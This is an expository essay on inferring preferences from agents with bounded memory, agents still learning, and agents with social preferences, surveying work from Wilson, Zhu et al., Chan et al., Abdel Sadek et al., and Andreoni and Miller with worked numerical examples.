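*Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Wilson, 2003) works out how an agent should use a memory that is too small for everything it learns. The agent receives signals about which of two equally likely situations it is in, and each signal is right with probability ρ. After each signal there is a small chance that the signals stop and the agent has to act. An agent with unlimited memory would count the signals of each kind. Wilson's agent has only N memory states and can use a signal only to move from one state to another.

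Suppose Omar hears one report at a time about a new restaurant, and each report is right three times out of four. He has three memory states: "bad", "unsure" and "good". He starts at "unsure" and moves to "good" after a good report or "bad" after a bad one. What should he do when a later report contradicts his verdict?

If Omar never changes his mind, the first report decides everything and he is right 75% of the time. If he returns to "unsure" after every contrary report, he is right about 81% of the time in the long run. He does best, at close to 90%, if he returns only rarely. Contrary reports arrive three times as often when his verdict is wrong as when it is right, so he still leaves the wrong verdict sooner, and he spends hardly any time unsure. But his chance of changing his mind has to stay well above the chance that the stream of reports ends.

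Wilson proves that this is the best rule in general when the stream is likely to be long. The agent moves up or down one state at a time and almost never leaves the two extreme states. Its probability of acting correctly approaches

1 / (1 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ)^(N−1)),

so with five memory states instead of three, Omar would be right almost 99% of the time.

Over a few reports, however, the same rule makes him look biased. Suppose he hears one bad report, moves to "bad", and most likely stays there through three good ones. A friend suggests dinner at the restaurant for £20. A good dinner would be worth £40 to Omar and a bad one nothing. Someone who remembered all four reports would be 90% sure that the restaurant is good and would go, but Omar declines. An observer who heard the same reports and assumes that Omar remembers them will infer that a good dinner is worth at most £22 to him. But Omar's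 memory leaves him only 10% sure that the restaurant is good, so he would decline even if a good dinner were worth £199 to him.

If an observer described Omar with Grether's formula, the exponent on the evidence would keep changing. One good report should move him from even odds to 3 to 1, but he moves to 9 to 1, the long-run odds for someone in the state "good", so the exponent is 2. After four good reports the odds should be 81 to 1, but his are still 9 to 1, so the exponent is 1/2. Griffin and Tversky found much the same pattern in people. When reports differ in strength, the best rule for a long stream uses only the strongest kind of report on each side, so Omar may seem not to care about details when he only lacks the memory to use them.

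Two people with small memories can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben each have five memory states, from 1 (capital punishment doesn't deter crime) to 5 (it does). Ann starts at 2 and Ben at 4, and both read the same four studies. The first and last suggest that capital punishment doesn't deter crime, and the middle two suggest that it does. Ann drops to 1 after the first study and most likely stays there. Ben drops to 3, climbs to 5 and most likely stays there. The studies are evenly split, yet both people end up more convinced than before. An observer could easily conclude that each wanted to be right about capital punishment.

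In a 1979 experiment that Wilson cites, supporters and opponents of capital punishment became more convinced of their views after reading the same studies. The model shows that limited memory could produce this pattern, but not that it did so in the experiment. In the 2014 published version of the paper, Wilson lists confirmation bias and polarisation among the behaviours that the optimal rule can explain.

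### Reasoning from a corrupted record

Wilson's agent chooses what to remember. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski instead model an agent whose memory decays on its own, and infer the rate of decay from the agent's actions.

Their test is a simulated T-maze. The agent starts in a hallway with a room below it and two exits at the top, each marked by a different object. The room contains a copy of one of these objects, and only the matching exit gives a reward, which shrinks with every step. The agent sees only the squares next to it, so it has to visit the room and remember the object until it reaches the junction.

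The agent keeps a record of what it has seen and done. At every step, each sighting of the object in this record has a probability θ of turning into a default value that carries no trace of the object. With θ = 0 the agent has perfect memory, and with θ = 1 it forgets the object immediately. It then applies Bayes' rule to whatever the record now contains:

b(s) ∝ Σ P(path | remembered actions) × Π P(remembered observation | state on the path).

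The sum runs over every path through the maze that ends in state s, and the product runs over the steps so far. The forgetful agent has to recalculate its belief from the beginning at every step, because an old entry in its memory may have changed since the previous step. An agent with a reliable memory can instead update its belief with each observation and then discard the observation.

The agent is Boltzmann-rational given this belief. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each of eleven values of θ, so each agent learned to act well despite its own rate of forgetting. The table shows typical behaviour at four of these values, with the chance that the agent still remembers a single sighting after three steps.

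| θ | Chance of surviving three steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the matching exit |
| 0.4 | 22% | Collects extra sightings of the object before leaving |
| 0.7 | 3% | Leaves, forgets the object and goes back to check before turning |
| 1 | 0% | Turns at random without visiting the room |

An observer who assumed perfect memory would struggle to explain the middle two rows. The extra time near the room is wasted if the agent remembers what it saw, so the observer might attribute it to noise or conclude that the agent likes being there.

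### Inferring how much an agent forgets

The observer in this study sees everything the agent sees and does, but not what it remembers. There are too many possible records to sum over exactly, so Zhu and colleagues use a *nested particle filter*. The outer particles are candidate values of θ. Each has its own set of inner particles, which are guesses at what the agent's record now contains. The nesting suits the problem because θ stays fixed while the record changes at every step.

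To see how one update works, suppose the observer compares θ = 0.1 with θ = 0.7, considers them equally likely, and has ten inner particles for each. The agent has just seen a ball in the room and stepped back into the hallway.

1. The program applies one step of forgetting to every guessed record. Under θ = 0.1, nine of the ten records still contain the ball. Under θ = 0.7, only three do.
2. It calculates the belief that the agent would form from each record, and from that the probability of each action. Suppose that an agent would turn back towards the room with probability 5% if it remembered the ball and 80% if it didn't.
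3. The observer sees the agent turn back. The average probability of this is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125 under θ = 0.1, and 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.575 under θ = 0.7.
4. The program multiplies the weight of each candidate by its average and rescales. The probability that θ = 0.7 rises from 50% to 82%.
5. It reweights the guessed records in the same way. Under θ = 0.7, the records without the ball now hold 97% of the weight.

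A single action has therefore provided evidence about how forgetful the agent is in general and about whether it has forgotten the ball now.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on simulated agents with all eleven values of θ, running each five times for 100 steps. By the end, the average estimate was within 0.0087 of the true value. The error was 90% lower after 45 steps than after the first step, and 95% lower after 78. Some values were harder to tell apart than others. When the true value was 0.4, 0.6 also seemed plausible for a while because agents with these two values often act alike. Inference was also slower and less accurate when the agents chose very randomly.

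The final error is very small partly because the problem was easy. The program only had to choose among eleven values of θ, one of which was always the true one. It was also given the layout of the maze, the form of the forgetting and the reward, so it had to infer how much the agents forgot but not what they wanted.

The researchers then trained an assistant to use these inferences. At each step it could do nothing, remind the agent of an earlier sighting for a small penalty, or recommend a move for a larger one. It was given the correct exit, but not the agent's θ or what the agent remembered. It learned to mostly leave agents alone when θ was 0.3 or lower. When θ was between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and recommendations, typically just before the agent had to turn. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on recommendations, because such an agent would forget a reminder almost at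 once.

This is sensible behaviour, and an assistant that treated all mistakes as noise would have had no reason to choose a reminder over a recommendation. However, the simulated agents believed every reminder and followed every recommendation when they were sufficiently unsure what to do, and real people may do neither. The paper also reports which hints the assistant gave, but not how much more reward the agents collected as a result.

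### When forgetting looks like indifference

If the observer doesn't know the reward, the last row of the table becomes ambiguous. An agent with no memory turns at random without visiting the room, and so does an agent with perfect memory that doesn't care which exit it takes. Visiting the room takes time, and neither agent would gain anything from it.

The ambiguity extends to less extreme agents. Suppose the matching exit is worth 1 and the other exit is worth w, and let m be the probability that an agent that looks once still remembers the object at the junction. Without looking, the agent can only guess, which is worth (1 + w)/2 on average. With probability m, looking replaces this guess with a certain 1, so the gain from looking is

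m × (1 − w)/2.

The agent looks if the gain from looking exceeds the cost of the delay. An agent with m = 0.2 and w = 0 has a poor memory and cares a lot, while one with m = 1 and w = 0.8 has a perfect memory and cares a little. Both gain 0.1, so the decision to look doesn't distinguish them. As with probability and utility, the observer learns only about the product of how well the agent remembers and how much it cares.

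The agents' choices after looking may not distinguish them either. Suppose the forgetful agent always makes the best choice it can. It remembers the object 20% of the time and guesses correctly in half of the other cases, so it reaches the matching exit 60% of the time. The other agent always remembers the object, but if it is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, a difference in value of 0.2 between the exits is small enough that it also chooses the matching one about 60% of the time.

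The observer can tell the two agents apart by changing how much the task depends on memory. If the observer put a copy of the object at the junction, the forgetful agent would always choose correctly, while the other would still be right only 60% of the time. A longer hallway would make the forgetful agent choose correctly less often and wouldn't affect the other. A large bonus for the matching exit would give an indifferent agent with a good memory a reason to visit the room, but an agent with no memory still wouldn't go.

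Forgetting sometimes makes the agent's goal easier to infer. An agent that goes back to check again must care which exit it takes, because an indifferent agent wouldn't have checked at all. The agent that forgets everything leaves no such evidence. An assistant that mistook it for an indifferent agent would not help it, even though it needs help the most.

Similarly, patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe, which is needed for remembering events, choose more randomly when deciding which option they prefer, according to research cited in *Influences of familiarity and recollection on value-based decision-making*. An observer who fitted a Boltzmann model to these choices would infer weak preferences or a low β, but the patient may have strong preferences and be unable to recall how the options differ.

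Forgetting can also create the appearance of a preference. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* reviews evidence that people tend to choose an option they remember, even a fairly unattractive one, over an option they can't recall properly. What people remember also depends partly on what they want. In two experiments, *What I Like Is What I Remember* found that the desirability of items had more influence on which ones came to mind when people were choosing than when they were just recalling a list. An observer therefore can't safely assume that someone's memory works the same way in a neutral test as it does when they choose. Memory may also influence what people value, since they may infer their own values from the actions they remember.

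### Inferring goals and memory together

IRL researchers do not seem to have published a method that infers both a reward function and a memory limit, or to have tested the T-maze model on people. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) is fairly close, but it adds memory to the learner's policy and does not estimate how much the expert remembers.

The economics paper *Stochastic Choice with Limited Memory* (Yegane, 2022) considers a person who sees options one at a time, forgets some of them and chooses the best one she still remembers. She always remembers the last option, but each new option gives her another chance to forget the earlier ones. If she remembers option x with probability q each time a new option appears, and two more options follow it, she still remembers it at the end with probability q².

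Suppose an observer records where Mina has lunch, including on days when one of three places is closed:

| Open | Thai | Pizza | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 64% | 14.4% | 21.6% |
| Thai and pizza | 80% | 20% | closed |
| Thai and soup | 80% | closed | 20% |
| Pizza and soup | closed | 40% | 60% |

If Thai is her favourite, she goes there whenever she remembers it. She chooses it 80% of the time against either of the other places alone, so she should choose it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time against both, and she does. Neither of the other places fits this pattern. She should choose pizza 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time, but she chooses it 14.4% of the time. Yegane proves that only the favourite can pass this test, so the observer can identify it, remove it and repeat the test on the remaining options.

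The test needs at least three options, so it can't rank the last two. Mina may prefer pizza and remember it 40% of the time, or she may prefer soup and remember it 60% of the time. Both explanations fit every number in the table. This model would therefore never show which option an agent prefers when there are only two, such as the exits of the T-maze.

The result also depends on strong assumptions. Mina must choose every open place at least occasionally. Since she always remembers the last place she saw, this is possible only if she always sees better places before worse ones, which is very unlikely in a real town. Yegane also notes that the method applies only if the person forgets as the model describes. The data can contradict the model, for example if Mina chose Thai over pizza 80% of the time but over soup 90% of the time. However, a different account of forgetting might pass the same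 tests and imply different preferences.

*Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2025) analyses agents who base each decision on a random sample of their past experiences. If their behaviour settles down, their choices look like those of people with perfect memories whose preferences vary at random. So an observer who sees only how often an agent makes each choice may be unable to tell whether its memory or its preferences are fluctuating.

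The passage of time offers further evidence because people forget more as it passes. *Role of Forgetting in Memory-Based Choice Decisions* (Mehta, Rajiv and Srinivasan, 2004) models shoppers who remember their earlier opinions of a brand with some error, which grows over time at a slowing rate. The researchers fitted the model to records of real liquid detergent purchases and estimated how much shoppers forgot. These data are much closer to real life than a simulated maze. But they don't show what shoppers remembered in the shop, so they can't confirm that someone changed brands because of forgetting rather than a wish for variety.

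An agent's behaviour can depend on the past even if its memory is not limited. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) explains such behaviour with a *reward machine*, a small set of rules that tracks the agent's progress through a task and changes what earns a reward accordingly. For example, an agent might go back to the room in the T-maze because its task includes a second visit. A reminder at the junction would help distinguish this explanation from forgetting. An agent that had forgotten the object would no longer need to go back, but one whose task includes a second visit still would.

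## Agents that are still learning

Even an agent with a perfect memory may change its behaviour as it learns what it likes. Suppose Lena joins a film service that offers comedies and thrillers. She watches ten of each, decides that she prefers thrillers, and then watches 18 thrillers and two comedies. An observer who assumes a fixed Boltzmann policy with β = 1 counts 28 thrillers and 12 comedies, and infers that she prefers thrillers by ln(28/12), or about 0.85. Using only the last 20 films, the observer would infer ln(18/2), or about 2.2.

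The observer could avoid this error by waiting until Lena's choices stop changing, but learners sometimes settle on the wrong option. If her first thriller is bad, she may watch nothing but comedies for a year. An observer who assumes a fixed policy will treat every comedy as new evidence that she prefers comedies, although all of these choices stem from one bad film.

### Helping someone who doesn't know what they like

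*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant with this problem. A *multi-armed bandit* is a set of options with random rewards, and the agent can learn an option's average reward only by trying it. In each round, a person asks for an option, the assistant decides which option they get, and the person experiences the reward. The assistant sees the requests but never the rewards.

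If the person already knows what they like and only makes occasional slips, the assistant can provide whatever they have asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the assistant's expected total loss then stays finite however long it runs. The same rule can fail when the person is still learning. Suppose comedies are always worth 0.6 to Lena, while a thriller is worth 1 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.8. She knows what comedies are worth, tries one thriller, and from then on asks for the genre with the better average so far. There is a 20% chance that the thriller is worth 0, in which case she keeps asking for comedies, the assistant keeps providing them, and she loses an average of 0.2 per film forever.

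The assistant can prevent this by sometimes showing Lena a film from each genre whether or not she asks for it, and doing so less and less often. She eventually learns the true average of every genre, while the enjoyment she loses to these trials, averaged over all films, shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for anyone who asks most often for the option with the best average so far.

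People who learn well on their own are not necessarily the easiest to help. Suppose Lena asks for the same genre again after a film she enjoyed and switches after one she didn't. If she enjoys 80% of thrillers and 60% of comedies, then on her own she would keep switching, and in the long run a third of her films would be comedies. But an assistant can tell from each request whether she enjoyed the last film, so it can keep count and choose as well as if it saw her rewards directly. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, learners of this type with an assistant earned 3.5 units of reward less than they would have by always choosing the best option, compared with 3.2 less for the best unaided learner.

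The assistant has to know that it is dealing with a learner. One simulated learner chose the option with the best average so far nine times out of ten and otherwise chose at random. An assistant trained on this type of learner added 2.1 units of reward over 50 rounds, but one that assumed the learner already knew the best option reduced the reward by 4.0. For three of the five types of learner, estimates of the rewards made under that assumption after five choices were worse than estimates made with no data. Chan and colleagues used no human data, and they call for research into how people learn.

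### What a change of behaviour reveals

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) extends the idea to agents that make a sequence of decisions and update their policy after each complete attempt at a task. The observer starts with a list of possible reward functions. For each one, it calculates the rewards the agent would have received on its last attempt, uses them to update a simulated agent, and checks how well the simulated agent predicts the real agent's next attempt.

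A learner can reveal more about his preferences than an expert. In one of their examples, button A usually gives an apple and button B a banana, but with probability ε the machine gives the other fruit. Suppose Sam's favourite fruit is worth 1 to him and the other −1, and β = 1. If he knows that ε is zero, he presses the button for his favourite 88% of the time. If he knows that ε is 1/2, he has no reason to prefer either button, so his choices reveal nothing about which fruit he likes.

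Now suppose Sam doesn't know how the machine works and expects 0 from both buttons. He presses one at random and gets an apple. If he likes apples, he now expects 1 from that button and presses it again with probability 73%, compared with 27% if he prefers bananas. These probabilities don't depend on ε, because the observer sees both the fruit and how Sam reacts to it.

Giles and Chan also built an environment in which potential shaping made four reward functions indistinguishable from an expert's behaviour. With β = 5, the observer could still identify the correct one by watching a learner. For example, a viewer who values thrillers at 8 and comedies at 6 will end up making the same choices as one who values them at 2 and 0. But if both initially expect 3 from any film and start with a comedy, the first viewer will be pleased and watch another comedy, while the second will switch to thrillers.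 The observer can use this difference only by knowing what the viewers expected at the start, which would be hard to establish for real people.

In a 5 × 5 grid, where the agents were also simulated, learners revealed more than experts when β was 2 but less when it was 10. The observer began by giving each of 25 reward functions a probability of 4%. When it mistook a learner for an expert, or the reverse, the probability of the true reward function had barely risen after 181 attempts. The results were usually much better when the observer assumed the right type of learner but got a setting of its learning rule wrong.

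### Inferring values from low regret

An observer who doesn't know how an agent learns may still assume that it learns well. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, use this assumption to infer how much advertisers value a click on their search-engine ads. They assume that each advertiser has low *regret*, which here means the reward lost compared with the best single bid, chosen with hindsight and used throughout. Economists usually assume instead that the bidders have reached an equilibrium, in which each bid is the best response to all the others, but this is unrealistic in a market where new campaigns start every day.

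The search engine knows all the bids and the rules of the auction, so it can work out what would have happened if an advertiser had always bid some other amount b′. Let ΔP be the number of extra clicks this would have brought and ΔC the extra cost. If the advertiser's regret is at most ε, the value v of a click must satisfy

v × ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε for every alternative bid b′.

Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks for £60. A higher bid would have brought 130 clicks for £90, and a lower one 80 clicks for £44. If the advertiser has no regret, the 30 extra clicks can't be worth more than the extra £30, so v, the value of a click, is at most £1. The last 20 clicks must be worth at least the £16 they cost, so v is at least 80p. If we allow a regret of £3, the range widens to between 65p and £1.10.

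If the advertiser had instead bid erratically and paid £66 for the same 100 clicks, no value per click would be consistent with zero regret. The smallest possible regret would be £3.60, and only if a click were worth 92p. Nekipelov and colleagues get their single best estimate in a similar way, but they measure regret as a share of the profit from the best fixed bid.

They applied the method to nine accounts that advertised on Bing, using one week of data. These advertisers changed their bids up to several times an hour, probably with the help of algorithms. In a typical account, about 30% of the ads fitted the model with almost no regret. For the rest, regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the advertisers were still learning. Average bids were about 60% of the inferred values. Only the advertisers knew the true values, so the researchers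 couldn't check their estimates. The method also assumes that an ad's value is constant, so an ad whose value changed during the week could appear to have high regret.

### What a no-regret learner gives away

Karim Abdel Sadek, Mark Bedaywi, Rhys Gould and Stuart Russell ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* how much anyone could infer from a learner of this kind. In the simplest version there is one state. In each round t, the learner takes an action a_t and receives the reward R\*(a_t), where R\* is the true reward function and has values between 0 and 1. The observer sees the action but not the reward, and proposes a reward function R_t. The learner is *no-regret* if

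max over a of Σ R\*(a) − Σ R\*(a_t) ≤ f(T), with both sums running over T rounds,

for some f(T) that grows more slowly than T. If f(T) = √T, for example, the learner loses at most 0.1 per round on average over 100 rounds, and at most 0.01 over 10,000.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in three ways, each added up over all the rounds:

- The *best-response distance* is the true reward lost by always taking the action that R_t ranks highest.
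- The *KL measure* is the KL divergence between the Boltzmann policies for R_t and R\*, so the observer also has to get the probabilities of the other actions right.
- The *norm-based measure* is the size of the error in the rewards themselves, such as the largest error for any action.

The observer can keep the best-response distance low with a very simple method, which is to give a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to everything else. The highest-ranked action in round t is then a_{t−1}, so the observer's loss in that round equals the learner's loss in the round before. In the first round the observer has to guess, which costs at most 1. The total is therefore

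The loss from the first guess plus Σ [max R\* − R\*(a_t)], summed from t = 1 to T − 1, is at most 1 + f(T).

If Lena tries three comedies before settling on thrillers, an observer who copies her repeats those three mistakes one film later and makes at most one more at the start. This limit on mistakes is useful for recommending films to Lena, but the observer has only imitated her.

An observer can also wait until the end and guess that the action the learner chose most often is the best one. With n actions, the learner chose that action at least T/n times, so it is at most n × f(T)/T worse than the best one. After 100 films with two genres and f(T) = √T, the genre Lena has watched most is at most 0.2 worse than the other. The greedy Lena who gave up on thrillers after one dud is not a no-regret learner, because her loss of 0.2 per film never shrinks.

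With several states, the observer can copy the learner's last action in each state. Abdel Sadek and colleagues claim a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states, and say the same proof applies. But the proof works only if each first guess loses at most 1 unit of reward. If a wrong guess led to a state with no rewards and no way out, the observer would lose reward in every later round. The result therefore seems to need an environment in which agents can recover from their mistakes.

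The other two measures require the observer to know how much better one action is than another, and a no-regret learner may never reveal this. Suppose Lena chooses thrillers from the start and never watches anything else. She has no regret whether she values thrillers at 1 and comedies at 0 or values both at 0.5, so the observer can't tell which is true. The two reward functions differ by 0.5 for each genre, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.25 under one of them. Observing her for longer doesn't help, and over T films the total error under one of the two reward functions is at least T/4.

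### Evidence from exploration and payments

This impossibility result is about the worst case, a learner that happens to start with the best action and never tries anything else. Most learners have to explore, and the way they explore can reveal how much better one option is than another. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that add a bonus to options they are uncertain about. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries an option more often. Such a learner goes back to comedies whenever the bonus makes up for their lower average. The number of returns is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the averages, so a viewer who tries comedies four times as often as another probably has a gap half as large.

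Guo and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the learner follows such a rule can estimate the rewards accurately, given enough data. They also prove that every learning rule involves a trade-off between how much the learner explores and how well anyone can estimate its rewards. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) has the more modest aim of recovering the differences in reward that the learner believes in while it is still exploring. If Lena has seen only bad thrillers, an observer could learn that she expects little from them, but not that she would enjoy a better one.

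An observer can also infer a learner's rewards by offering payments, as *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) does to infer the utilities of no-regret learners in games. Suppose someone offers Lena money for every comedy she watches. If she values the two genres equally, even a small payment will eventually make her switch to comedies. If thrillers are worth 1 more to her, she will switch only for a payment worth more than 1. The observer can thus distinguish the two reward functions that both fit her unpaid behaviour, provided the observer knows how much she values money.

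Even by offering payments, an observer can learn only some of a player's utilities. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) explains that adding an amount to a player's utilities doesn't change how the player compares its own actions if the amount depends only on what the other players do.

### Learners that keep trying everything

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner that makes Boltzmann choices based on its current estimate of the rewards. They assume that the estimate approaches the truth, so that its largest error in each round, summed over T rounds, is at most some f(T) that grows more slowly than T. Since β is fixed, this learner keeps choosing its worse options some of the time. If Lena's reward for thrillers is 1 higher than for comedies and β = 1, she will go on watching comedies about 27% of the time, and the observer can work out the difference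 in reward from this percentage.

The observer's method is to count. If p_t(a) is the fraction of earlier rounds in which the learner took action a, the estimate is

R_t(a) = (1/β) × [ln p_t(a) − the average of ln p_t(a′) over all actions a′] + a constant.

The constant sets the sum of the rewards, which the choices can't reveal. Early choices, made before Lena knew what she liked, stay in the count, but their influence shrinks as she watches more films. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in round t is at most

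(1/κ) × [ (2/β) × √(2 ln(2n(T − 1)/δ)/(t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(t − 1) ]

once the learner has tried every action. Here κ is the lowest probability of any action, either in the record so far or in the policy that the learner is approaching. The first term inside the brackets comes from the randomness of the learner's choices, and the second from its own mistakes about the rewards. Both shrink towards zero.

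They shrink slowly, though. With β = 1, δ = 5% and f(t) = √t, the error after 1,000 films is guaranteed only to be below about 1.2, which is larger than the difference the observer is trying to measure. The real error would probably be much smaller. If Lena's tastes had been settled all along, the inferred difference would typically be off by only 0.07. The guarantee is weaker for learners that choose better. With β = 5, Lena would choose comedies less than 1% of the time, and the limit on the error would be about 11 times higher.

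In an environment with several states, the observer counts choices in each state separately, and the guarantee gives less weight to states the learner rarely visits. This method recovers the differences between action values within a state, so the ambiguity from potential shaping remains.

| What the observer must get right | No-regret learner | Learner that converges to Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|
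| The best action | Proved, with a loss of at most 1 + f(T) in one state | Conjectured |
| The Boltzmann policy | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The size of every reward | Impossible in general | Proved, once the learner has tried every action |

The conjecture for one state is that the observer can keep the total KL divergence to order β√(nT). Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect a similar result for several states, and show that these results would also limit the best-response distance. The averaging method already seems to give a weaker guarantee for one state. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 2e worse than the best one, and the KL divergence is at most 2βe. Unlike the conjectured guarantee, this one gets worse when the learner rarely takes some action, and it applies only after the learner has tried every action.

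### Whether real learners fit the assumptions

The theorems assume that the learner's true preferences stay the same and that an action always gives the same reward. But thrillers vary in quality, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the case of random rewards open. The averaging method also requires the observer to know β. The paper includes no experiments, so evidence about whether people learn well enough must come from elsewhere.

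In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) tested the low-regret assumption on 120 people in simulated advertising auctions. Groups of five competed in one auction per second for 25 minutes, and the researchers assigned each player a value per click of between 21 and 45 coins. Regret fell over time, but players kept changing their bids and never settled into an equilibrium. In the second half of the session, the players with the highest value fell less than 6% short of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest value fell more than 50% short.

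Because Nisan and Noti knew the true values, they could also check the inferences. In an auction where the best strategy is to bid one's true value, the low-regret method had a typical error of 23.4%, the same as averaging each player's bids. In the format that search engines commonly used, its error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% and 30.6% for two methods based on equilibrium, although only the larger gap was statistically significant. The low-regret method did badly for the players with the lowest value, and in the second format it overestimated their values by 37% on average. These players could do well only by accepting the worst advertising positions, but they kept bidding too much.

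Nisan and Noti treat this overbidding as irrational but suggest that a desire to win may partly explain it. If some players enjoyed winning for its own sake, their regret was lower than it looked, because the assigned value was only part of what they wanted. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, found something similar in data from Bing. No-regret models predicted advertisers' bids better than equilibrium models did, and better still when the researchers assumed that advertisers also cared about being visible. However, a habit of bidding for prominent positions could produce the same bids.

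An AI system meets the no-regret condition if it chooses its actions with an algorithm that has been proven to meet it and the assumptions of the proof hold. Nekipelov and colleagues mention several such algorithms, including Hedge, which shifts probability towards the actions that have done best so far. For a system trained in another way, a researcher could measure its regret on tasks with known rewards, as Nisan and Noti did with people, but low regret on those tasks would not guarantee low regret on others.

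## Agents that care about others or about who they are

Some bidders in Nisan and Noti's auctions may have wanted to win as well as earn money. People also care about what happens to others and what their choices reveal about them, so an observer who ignores these motives will interpret gifts as mistakes.

Suppose Clara can take $6 and leave a stranger with $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger with $5. She takes the $5. She may want the stranger to have more money, in which case an observer can add the stranger's money to her reward function. Or she may not want to be someone who would take the extra dollar. Then the outcomes alone are not enough to predict her choice, because she might choose differently between the same two outcomes if she interprets the choice differently.

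### Other people's payoffs in the reward function

A simple way to include the stranger is to take a weighted average of the two payoffs. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, use a version that they credit to Charness and Rabin (2002):

U = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other person's payoff.

The weight w equals ρ when the agent is ahead of the other person and σ when the agent is behind. An agent with a positive weight wants the other person to have more, and one with a negative weight would pay to reduce what the other person has. For Clara, taking $6 is worth 6(1 − ρ) + ρ = 6 − 5ρ, and the equal split is worth 5. Choosing the equal split therefore implies that her ρ is at least 0.2, unless she made a slip.

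Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) proposed instead that people dislike inequality:

U = own payoff − a × max(other − own, 0) − b × max(own − other, 0).

Here a measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, and b how much it dislikes being ahead. With two people, this is the same function as the weighted average, with ρ = b and σ = −a. So as long as Clara is ahead, the observer can't tell whether she cares about the stranger or dislikes the gap between them. The two motives lead to different choices when she is behind. Given the chance to raise the stranger's payoff from $5 to $9 while keeping $5 herself, she would take it if she cared about the stranger, but not if she disliked inequality.

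### Testing whether giving is consistent

Both formulas assume a particular shape for the utility function. Economists can also test whether *any* utility function over the two payoffs could explain someone's choices.

Suppose Clara has 40 tokens to divide between herself and a stranger. In round 1, a token is worth 3 points if she keeps it and 1 point if she passes it on. In round 2, it is worth 1 point if she keeps it and 3 if she passes it on. She chooses as follows:

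| Round | Tokens kept | Tokens passed | Clara's points | Stranger's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 15 |

In round 1, Clara chose 15 points for herself and 35 for the stranger. She could have produced the round 2 result instead by keeping about 12 tokens and passing 15, with 13 left over, so she apparently prefers the round 1 result. But in round 2 she could have had the round 1 result, also with 13 tokens left over, and she chose the other one. No utility function that always increases with both payoffs can explain both choices.

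The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) extends this check to any number of choices. One result is directly revealed preferred to another if the agent chose it when the other was also within its budget, and indirectly revealed preferred if a chain of such choices leads from the first to the second. GARP requires that if result A is revealed preferred to B, directly or indirectly, the agent never chose B when A would have left part of the budget unspent.

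The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a utility function can explain choices from budgets like these exactly when an observer can find two numbers for each round: the utility u of the chosen result, and the value λ of an extra token, which has to be positive. As Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, explains, this condition is also equivalent to GARP. With 40 tokens in each round, the numbers have to satisfy

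u_j ≤ u_k + λ_k × (tokens needed to buy result j in round k − 40)

for every pair of rounds j and k.

Suppose Clara had instead chosen 60 points for herself and 20 for the stranger in round 1, and 31 and 27 in round 2. The second result would have cost about 37.3 tokens in round 1, and the first about 66.7 in round 2. If λ is 1 in both rounds, the conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2.7 and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 26.7. The observer can satisfy both by setting u₁ between 2.7 and 26.7 above u₂. With the original choices, each result would have cost 26.7 tokens in the other round, so each would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

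Once the observer has these numbers, a utility function that explains all the choices is

U(x) = the smallest value of u_k + λ_k × (tokens needed to buy x in round k − 40) over all rounds k.

Many utility functions will usually fit an agent's choices, so Krishnamurthy recommends estimating the whole set. Krishnamurthy also points out that the choices reveal only the order of the results, because any increasing transformation of a utility function leads to the same choices. The requirement that more points are always better rules out a utility of zero everywhere, which would otherwise fit any data. However, the test can't detect the sign reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since an agent that minimises −U also passes.

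### How consistently people give

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, gave a task like Clara's to 176 economics students. In each of 8 or 11 rounds, a student divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous recipient. The number of tokens and how many points they were worth varied, and each point was worth 10 cents. The researchers then picked one of each student's rounds at random and paid the student and the recipient according to that division.

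The students' choices were very consistent. Only 18 students violated GARP or one of two related axioms, and a small change would have removed the problem for all but three of them, or 1.7% of the total. Andreoni and Miller also simulated people who chose at random, and 78% violated the axioms over 8 rounds and 95% over 11. The test is therefore fairly demanding, although about a fifth of random choosers would pass the shorter version.

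The students were consistent in different ways, and 43% of them fitted one of three simple utility functions exactly:

| Type | Utility function | Exact fit | Exact or closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own payoff | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Equal shares | The smaller of the two payoffs | 14.2% | 30.4% |
| Largest total | The sum of the two payoffs | 6.2% | 22.4% |

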